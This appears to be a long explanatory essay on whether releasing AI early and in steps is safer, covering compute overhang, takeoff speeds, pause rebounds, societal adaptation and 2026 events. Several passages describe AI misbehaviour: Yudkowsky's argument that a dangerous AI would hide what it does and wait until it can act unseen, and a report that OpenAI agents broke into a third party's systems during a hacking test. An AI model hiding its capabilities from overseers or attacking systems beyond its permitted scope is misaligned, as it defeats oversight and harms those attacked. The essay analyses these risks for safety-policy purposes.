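# Is gradual AI deployment safer? The overhang and societal-adaptation arguments

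## What is the argument for releasing AI early and in steps?

Gradual deployment is an approach to artificial intelligence in which developers build powerful systems soon and release them as a series of increasingly capable models, adjusting after each one. Releasing models this way is called iterative deployment, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats it as policy. Supporters think gradual deployment is safer than holding back and releasing powerful AI late, because they expect it to leave less computing power unused, give society time to adjust, and teach developers lessons that make later systems safer. One common alternative is the straight shot, in which developers build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without releasing any products on the way. Another is a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to AI development, usually to the largest training runs.

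Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI systems. A compute overhang (older texts say "hardware overhang") is computing power that already exists but that the best AI does not yet use, so one new method or decision could cause a sudden jump in AI capability. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take until AI matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the work of making AI behave as people intend), defined "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Societal adaptation means changes in laws, institutions, defences and habits that reduce the harm from a given level of AI capability.

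### Altman's essay and the argument behind it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that a gradual transition would let people and institutions see what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. He also argued that, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, a developer would learn more by running weaker systems in the real world than by planning without that experience, and would face fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. The most extreme of these is the first critical try, when people first rely on an AI that could defeat them if it were misaligned, so nobody could correct a failure.

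In the essay, Altman went well beyond gradualism by reporting that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI comes soon and the takeoff after it is slow. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and, by leaving less of a compute overhang, to make a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff would then give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

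Later in 2023, two researchers with no connection to OpenAI's leadership laid out the premises behind that sentence one by one, adding that neither of them fully believed the argument.

The researchers start from the view that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer, because safety work and government have to keep pace with what AI can do. A fast takeoff leaves no time to respond, or to reach agreements once the danger is clear. In a discontinuous takeoff, capabilities jump suddenly, so a new system can be too capable for the existing safeguards. A takeoff can also be continuous and still fast. Continuity matters even then, because developers hope to use each generation of models to help align the next, and that works only while the gap between generations is small. The researchers acknowledged one drawback, which is that a slow takeoff gives powerful models more time to spread to more people.

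They then claimed that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, for two reasons. The first is that they thought the overhang was plausibly low in 2023 and liable to grow later through better chips, a rush of capital or a moratorium on large training runs. The second is that developers can choose to go slowly if they can agree to, and agreement looked easier among the companies of 2023 than among whoever might come after them.

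But hurrying shortens the time before takeoff, so the argument also needs a month during takeoff to be worth more than a month before it. The researchers gave reasons to think it is: safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, legislators usually act after a technology has appeared, and people learn to cope with AI partly by using it. Christiano quantified the trade-off by supposing that hurrying loses *L* months before takeoff and gains *G* months during it, and that each later month is worth *v* earlier ones. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if *v* × *G* is greater than *L*. For example, losing a year to gain half a year breaks even if the later time is worth twice as much. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the danger, which favours hurrying. He still judged that AI progress had probably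 turned from net good to net harm around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The last premise is that a safe path exists under these conditions. Proponents hope that leading developers will slow down together once a test reveals a dangerous ability, and that this will allow enough time. Meanwhile, AI assistants would do much of the alignment research. The idea is that checking such research is easier than producing it, and that fairly narrow, harmless systems can help. The researchers said they understood this part of the case least well. It depends on lessons from today's models applying to superhuman ones, which many critics deny they will.

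They also conceded that long timelines followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, because the takeoff would be just as smooth and long, with extra years to prepare beforehand. In this argument, early AI improves safety only by slowing the takeoff, so anyone who could get a slow takeoff without it would have no reason to hurry.

### Developing, releasing and building chips

Advocates and critics both tend not to distinguish between a company developing AI early, releasing it to the public, and building more computing hardware, but the premises of the argument for early, gradual release do not support all three.

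The case for developing AI early rests on the claims that short timelines are linked to slow takeoff and that time is more valuable during takeoff. Neither claim depends on releasing AI to the public. A company aiming straight for superintelligence could use every available chip, and so leave no overhang, while keeping its models private.

The arguments for release are different. Voters and legislators can adjust only to systems they know about, and if a laboratory makes gradual progress in private, the public sees a sudden jump when the system is released. The two researchers added that if a company withholds a model, someone else may release a similar one later, with a larger jump for the public, and that deployment can yield evidence about alignment. These are reasons for small steps, and they would apply equally to a developer who began ten years later.

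The argument does not by itself support making more chips. The worry about overhang is a reason to use compute that already exists, and the researchers listed sudden growth in the supply of compute among the dangers. Making more chips fits the argument only with a further assumption, such as that the best AI systems use new hardware as soon as it arrives. Critics noticed this tension when Altman set out to raise money for chip manufacturing, and some concluded that the safety argument was a rationalisation. Altman has since defended the spending on other grounds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) attributes "buying huge amounts of compute" to a belief in universal prosperity.

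### Did short timelines make coordination easier?

The coordination claim was specific enough to check. The researchers wrote that in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models. All were Western, and most accepted that AI was dangerous. Training also took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Over time, commercial incentives might draw in new companies, staff might leave to found competitors, and Chinese developers might reach the frontier, which would make agreement harder for political reasons. The researchers acknowledged that later labs could be more careful if understanding of the risks spread.

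Readers of Altman's essay immediately objected that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had greatly intensified the race among developers. They argued that short timelines might help coordination if the leading company put its effort into coordinating, but that the launch had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse. This objection applies more to release than to development, since a model kept in the laboratory would have given competitors much less to chase. Altman's essay itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

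By OpenAI's account, there are still only a few labs at the frontier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed safety rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Lehane did not expect that to protect anyone for long, because models from around the world, including open ones that anybody can download, will increasingly approach today's frontier. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI likewise doubts that frontier hacking ability will remain with a few American labs.

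Some of the caution has lasted too. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

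AI labs have agreed on some safety commitments, but a common rule on when everyone must slow down is harder to agree on. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI pointed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 leading labs signed at a global summit. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had already suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier capability. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the 2026 proposal leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful labs do not fall behind, and it described its own halt to training in September as coming "at a real competitive cost".

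This evidence doesn't refute the claim that coordination would have been even harder with a later start, since nobody can observe what would have happened. But it does reduce the benefit that can be claimed for hurrying. For nearly four years the developers were few and publicly worried, and the boldest offers to slow down came at the end of that period, after the systems had become alarming. Visible danger seems to have encouraged coordination more than an early start did.

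### Who sets the speed of takeoff?

A blunter objection is that a company cannot choose a slow takeoff. How fast AI improves after reaching human level depends mostly on the technology, and a developer can reliably only make AI reach that level sooner. It may then face the downsides of short timelines without getting a slow takeoff.

One defender of the strategy argued for it by comparing two hypothetical worlds. In the first, the technology permits a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they accelerate. In the second, overhangs largely determine takeoff speed and alignment is only tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival averages 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed jump from 5% to 50%,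 which is disputed. If acceleration instead raised the chance from 40% to 45% in the second world and cut it from 15% to 5% in the first, holding back would give the higher average, 27.5% compared with 25%.

### OpenAI's policy since the essay

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but on narrower grounds than in 2023. In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI explained that it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it then pictured AGI as a single transformative moment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasoned that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It allows for exceptions in which it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed but not the AI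 itself.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves. In April 2026 Altman again called iterative deployment a long-held strategy, saying that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". He said it was not the company's only safety strategy, and he expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

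None of these three statements includes the overhang argument, which claims that building AI sooner prevents a later jump. OpenAI still gives societal adaptation and learning from use as official reasons, but it has not announced that it abandoned the overhang argument.

In the 2023 essay, OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Something close to that happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had compromised a third party's systems during a test of hacking skill, and a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended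 for release. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed parts of Astra's release and planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first.

OpenAI slowed down but kept releasing models in steps. The proviso concerned the harms of deployment, however, and the hacking incident happened during testing. Gradual release offers little protection against a system that does damage before its release. By late September, OpenAI wanted more than lessons from use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

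The argument for hurrying was that giving up time before takeoff would gain time during it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". If that is right, there is no time before takeoff left to give up, and a month of delay now adds time during takeoff, when, according to the argument, time is most valuable. The remaining safety case against slowing down depends on whether a delay would let unused compute build up and make the rest of the takeoff faster.

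## Does moving early leave less unused computing power?

The argument that an early start prevents a later jump depends on how spending grows. An industry that spends a few million dollars a year on AI can spend a hundred times as much within a few years because the money and chips already exist, but an industry that spends hundreds of billions can't. As Christiano described in 2023, if AI companies buy every available chip today, they can train bigger models next year. For the next increase they have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to produce more, and for the one after that they have to wait for new factories. Easy software improvements also run out, since one found now can't add to a burst of progress later.

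Christiano imagined that a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more but worse computers. He thought the world would have been safer, because scaling up further would have become prohibitively expensive and AI would already have occupied a much larger share of the world's computers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might then have been several times slower. By 2023 he was less keen on acceleration, partly because society had begun to work seriously on understanding and adapting to the AI it already had.

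### Two meanings of "overhang"

Altman's essay didn't define compute overhang, and some readers thought the argument was backwards. They pointed out that if AGI came soon, companies would by then have bought far less compute than they could, so the overhang would be large.

These readers meant chips that sit idle before a breakthrough. Whether an early start reduces that kind of overhang depends on what AGI still requires. If it requires only more scaling, scaling early uses the idle chips. But if it requires an insight nobody has had yet, chips accumulate until somebody has it, and building them faster makes the eventual jump in capability bigger.

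Others used "overhang" to mean the efficiency gains still available after a breakthrough. The first AGI will probably run on wasteful algorithms and could help find better ones, letting the same chips support far more AI. Short timelines affect this kind of overhang in two opposing ways, though one reader thought they obviously reduce it. Fewer chips exist if AGI arrives early, whereas after a ten-year delay it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. But a company that reaches AGI early by spending heavily on crude algorithms also leaves more efficiency gains for the AI to find.

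### Christiano's estimate

In 2023, Christiano roughly estimated whether it was worth hurrying to improve language model agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task step by step. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. He reasoned that if they were investing only millions in agents, a little extra money could improve agents suddenly, and it might be better for that improvement to happen early.

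This is the earlier trade-off between *L* and *G*, counted per day. Each day lost now gains *r* days later, each worth *v* present days, so the net gain is *rv* − 1. Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5 and *v* was 2, which makes the net gain zero. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and with *v* still at 2, the net gain ranges from −1 to +0.8. A higher *v* would strengthen the case for hurrying, but he would still have discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety.

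Christiano's footnote to the estimate is a stronger objection to the general case for hurrying. Averaged over every kind of AI progress, *r* must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day makes everything happen a day earlier. The net gain is then −1, a pure loss. Only progress in neglected areas can win back time, and progress in heavily funded ones loses more. Christiano put *r* above zero for software and AI-specific investment but "well below 0" for more or better compute, so his own model counts against building chips. If *r* for chips were −0.5, for instance, each day of acceleration from building them would lose the equivalent of two days.

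Agents are no longer neglected either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series by a research group that tracks the AI industry, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. The value of *r* for agents is probably much lower now than it was in 2023.

Compounding gains alone don't settle whether early progress gives back any time, though some critics cite them to argue that it doesn't. If AI capability grows by a fixed percentage each year, a discovery worth a month of progress brings every later milestone forward by one month. Milestones stay one month early even as the gap in capability widens, so *r* is zero. A positive *r* requires growth to slow as the easy gains run out, and a negative *r* requires early success to attract more money and talent than it uses up. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI suggested a positive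 value.

### What training leaves behind

Even a company that uses every chip it can get will have an overhang when it finishes training a model. Training takes far more computation than running one copy of the model, so the cluster that trained it can immediately run a great many copies.

A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Running the model takes about 2. A cluster that trains a model on *D* tokens in 100 days can therefore process about 3*D* tokens in the next 100 days, whatever the size of the model. If *D* is 15 trillion, that is about 5 million tokens a second, or some 500,000 copies working at 10 tokens a second each. This illustration assumes that chips run models as efficiently as they train them. They are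 usually less efficient at generating text, so the real number would be lower, but still very large.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, made this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025). MIRI also argued that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs a large part of the world's compute might be just clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and soon afterwards the same resources could support a thousand AIs that think far faster than people. There seems to be plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

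*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines how early spending affects the speed of takeoff. In this model, capability depends on investment, hardware efficiency (computation per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per unit of computation). Takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed level. If developers reach that level sooner by spending more, they will have made less progress on software, so the AI will have more easy improvements left to find. There will also be more copies of the AI to look for them. Under the usual scaling rules, 100 times the spending means about 10 times as much training data, and so about 10 times as many copies afterwards.

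When the modeller made investment rise three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. Several of the inputs were arbitrary, so the direction of the change matters more than the numbers. The modeller had initially expected early investment to soften the takeoff. In the model, investing early makes no difference to the peak speed if timelines are long enough for spending to reach its ceiling anyway.

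The best reply came in a comment on the model. The model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, but that room was doubling every couple of years as the world bought more AI chips, and spending quickly gives it less time to grow. Moving early therefore reduces one overhang while enlarging another, and nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

### The rebound after a pause

People often use the overhang argument against a pause. If developers stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they might make several years of progress in a few months when the pause ends.

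RobertM, a participant in online debates about AI safety, disputed this in *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023), arguing that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress requires, including chip research, factories, better algorithms and new staff. Much of that work has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't do it all at once after the pause. RobertM added that an overhang reduces the time available with powerful models only if developers use it up in less time than the takeoff would otherwise have taken. If both would take two years, no time is lost.

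One commenter replied by estimating the effect of a three-year pause. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would release three new generations, each four times better than the last, for a factor of 64. Algorithms would improve by at least another factor of 64. Each year, companies would also double what they were willing to spend on a single training run, for a factor of 8. Together these would make the first run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times larger. RobertM objected that this assumed both that Nvidia would ignore a collapse in demand from its biggest customers and that the labs' willingness to spend would keep growing during the pause. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells to gamers, and that demand for running existing models would continue to rise.

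The trend since then suggests that the estimate was much too high. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which is a factor of 2.2 over three years, not 64. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 on Epoch AI's figures, or 36-fold over three years. Buying more chips must account for most of the difference, a factor of about 16. The commenter's figures for chips and spending implied 512-fold growth in compute. Replacing that with 36 and keeping the commenter's guess for algorithms gives a jump of about 2,300 times.

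That would still be enormous, but it assumes the pause doesn't affect chip purchases. Most of the growth came from extra spending, so RobertM's point about demand matters a great deal. How far demand would fall depends on what the pause covers. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced AI labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, image and video models, and systems that recommend posts and adverts. A cap on the largest training runs would leave most of that demand in place, along with most research on algorithms. If such a cap lasted a decade, anyone who broke it could quickly build something far more powerful than everyone else had.

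Another participant in the discussion preferred to pause the most advanced chip factories, because nobody can quickly make up for a factory that opens five years late. The overhang argument is strongest against a long cap on training that leaves chip production alone, and much weaker against a pause that covers both.

### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. A journalist who found the plan hard to reconcile with the essay pointed out that even 1% of that sum would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

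In the discussion that followed, a defender of the plan argued that bringing AI forward leads to a slower takeoff. A critic answered with two thought experiments. In the first, a century of technical progress happens overnight. AGI arrives the next day and the takeoff is extremely fast, so bringing AI forward doesn't always slow the takeoff. In the second, everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years and then carries on as before, which delays AI without changing the speed of the takeoff. A developer who wants a slow takeoff should therefore hurry everything except the bottleneck, which most people who worry about compute overhang think is chips. The defender conceded having got "carried away" with the idea that every technology has a dangerous overhang.

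Someone who works on AI chips offered a better defence, arguing that the danger comes from idle chips suddenly being used. On this view, a growing supply is fairly safe if each new chip is used immediately, because developers can see the effects of each increase and correct problems as they appear. New AI chips are also specialised for current kinds of model, so they might not suit a radically different and more dangerous design. The critic doubted that specialisation would help much, because a huge expansion of chipmaking would probably increase the supply of flexible chips too. The defence also doesn't address the copies of a model that a cluster can run after training.

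MIRI concluded that the overhang argument had been an "excuse" for racing, and that Altman's rush to build computing hardware had shown it to be hollow. Altman's motives don't determine whether the argument is true, but OpenAI has kept expanding its computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

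### ChatGPT's effect on investment

Releasing a product can use up an overhang by showing people what AI can already do. It can also attract investment that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where much of this debate took place, estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment.

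Christiano thought this gave ChatGPT too much credit. He argued that people had been underestimating language models and would soon have realized it anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. Habryka then explained that he was counting total AI investment that year, which he put at $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5%. Christiano still thought the release had brought powerful AI forward by only one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected an unusually large share of the new money to go towards AGI.

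If ChatGPT only moved spending forward by a few months, growth should have slowed afterwards, and it did. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The slowdown fits Christiano's account, but it would also fit a lasting increase in investment followed by more ordinary growth, and 2.5-fold a year is still fast.

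### AI compute in 2026

Spending is now so high that the limit in Christiano's argument may be only a few years away. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the industry's total to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

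The leading labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply, which is possible only while their share of that supply rises. Epoch AI gave an example in which two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. Epoch AI thought this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

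This is good evidence for the basic mechanism, because heavy spending today does make a slowdown likely later. But in a takeoff, AI might speed up the economy and chip production enough to remove the limit, so the slowdown could fail to happen when people most needed it.

Few AI chips seem to be idle. In 2026 the price of renting them rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI judged that a shortage of compute was probably near. But a lab with a breakthrough could outbid other users for the compute that the leading labs don't yet control. There is also room to use chips more efficiently. Epoch AI reported in November that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Any future efficiency gain will also apply to far more hardware than it would have in 2023. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the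 Nvidia chip that drove the boom of 2023.

These figures also help estimate how much computing power would build up during a delay. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate it grows by about 13% in six weeks, the minimum length of the delay that Anthropic announced for its next model, and most of the new chips would run existing models. An overhang of that size is small compared with the jumps that worried Altman in 2023. A one-year halt to large training runs would create a much larger overhang, because the stock would triple again unless chip production also slowed.

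## Would a gradual takeoff give society enough time to respond?

Even if an early start slows the takeoff, that improves safety only if people notice the danger and can change laws and defences before AI outgrows them. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that they would have an opportunity to do so. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. Investors would also have good reason to fund it. If a company could raise money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

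Christiano expected economic output to double in eight years (9% growth a year) before it doubled in two (41%), in addition to the four-year doubling (19%) that defines a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%. People living through a slow takeoff could hardly miss what was happening, and would have some time to test safety methods and make policy.

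Christiano expected even a slow takeoff to happen within a few years, and warned that people could easily bungle it unless they prepared in advance. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a later model, by Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in only about three years. Although Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

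### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, disputed the argument in 2021, denying that an AI with most of the technology must have most of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 more and grows explosively if it produces 1.001. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, with very few visible effects before AI crosses it.

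Christiano had already argued in 2018 that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can produce a very broad gain in ability.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a dangerous AI would reveal itself. He argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing and wait. The first AI to act would be one that could hide everything. He thought governments would waste a warning even if they got one, as they had with Covid. It arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

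In the same exchange, Christiano predicted that bad coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff. Eventually AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This is fast, but it starts from the pace of human researchers, and heavy spending would already have used up the easy gains. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day began using it. That supports using AI in research as it improves, which can be done without selling it to the public.

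His forecast about coding has held up well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Christiano's first doubling may therefore have arrived, at least at Anthropic.

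World output still grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Neither the eight-year doubling nor the four-year one has happened. Yudkowsky had expected regulation and slow institutions to keep growth on trend while AI became dangerous. The four-year doubling could still come and provide the warning Christiano described, but other researchers have argued that people could lose control of AI first.

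Warnings have come from tests and accidents instead. The OpenAI agents that broke into another organisation's systems in 2026 didn't wait until they could do it unnoticed. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's second objection, though an AI that was waiting would look well behaved until it acted.

### How a society adapts to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can act on the first two stages by changing what AI can do or who can get it, while adaptation covers the other three.

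A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Defence, such as training staff or limiting who can open sensitive files, makes the emails fail when they arrive. Remedy reduces the damage after a successful theft, for example by having planted false documents among the real ones.

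To keep adapting to AI, a society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues point out that countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage might be permanent. They recommend releasing frontier models in stages to give everyone else longer to prepare. The extra time helps only to the extent that people use it to adapt.

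The time to respond is limited because AI capabilities get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the interval between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability from everyone forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

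Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability or by forecasting its arrival. In that time, they could help power and water companies improve their security, get the newest AI into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. But a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner doubts that society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with criminals who get better tools but none with machines smarter than themselves.

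Extra staff and money can speed up some of this work. One safety researcher argued that other parts take calendar time, because people have to refine arguments, gather evidence, write textbooks and win over doubters, until every group with a supercomputer is persuaded. To the extent that this is true, years before takeoff are worth more than people who argue for hurrying assume.

### The pace of AI and the pace of law

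METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human takes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis, had also found tenfold yearly growth, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November.

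The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its obligations for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Getting from proposal to enforcement took more than five years, longer than the whole takeoff in Davidson's model. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI could do would have grown about a hundredfold in the last two of those years.

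Still, the Act is also good evidence for releasing AI early. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, the European Parliament added requirements for such models to its version of the bill. Legislators responded to a product they could see, as Altman's essay predicted. A law that obliges developers to assess each new model also stays current much longer than one that lists particular dangerous abilities, because it doesn't need rewriting every time capability doubles.

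METR's figure probably overstates how quickly AI becomes useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's measure with the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate. The forecasts were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. This gives institutions more time than the benchmark implies, although a constant gap of that size would add only about a year and a half if task length grew tenfold a year. Naam found that the gap was widening, which would add more time.

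Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, think slow adoption will give society most of the time it needs to respond. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world, because no single capability threshold matters much, and that even a long-term economic transformation is uncertain. Businesses have to reorganise their work around a new tool before they gain much from it, and hospitals and banks also have to satisfy regulators. On this view, a sudden advance in AI capabilities needn't cause equally sudden changes in the rest of society.

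World growth of 3% is consistent with both that view and Yudkowsky's. Slow adoption softens harms that depend on millions of organisations changing what they do, such as mass unemployment, but it helps much less with harms that need only one quick adopter, such as a gang of hackers or an AI lab that uses its newest model to develop the next one.

### Cyber capability in 2026

Hacking is the clearest case so far of a dangerous ability that improved in public view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security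 and no deliberately planted way in.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
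| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

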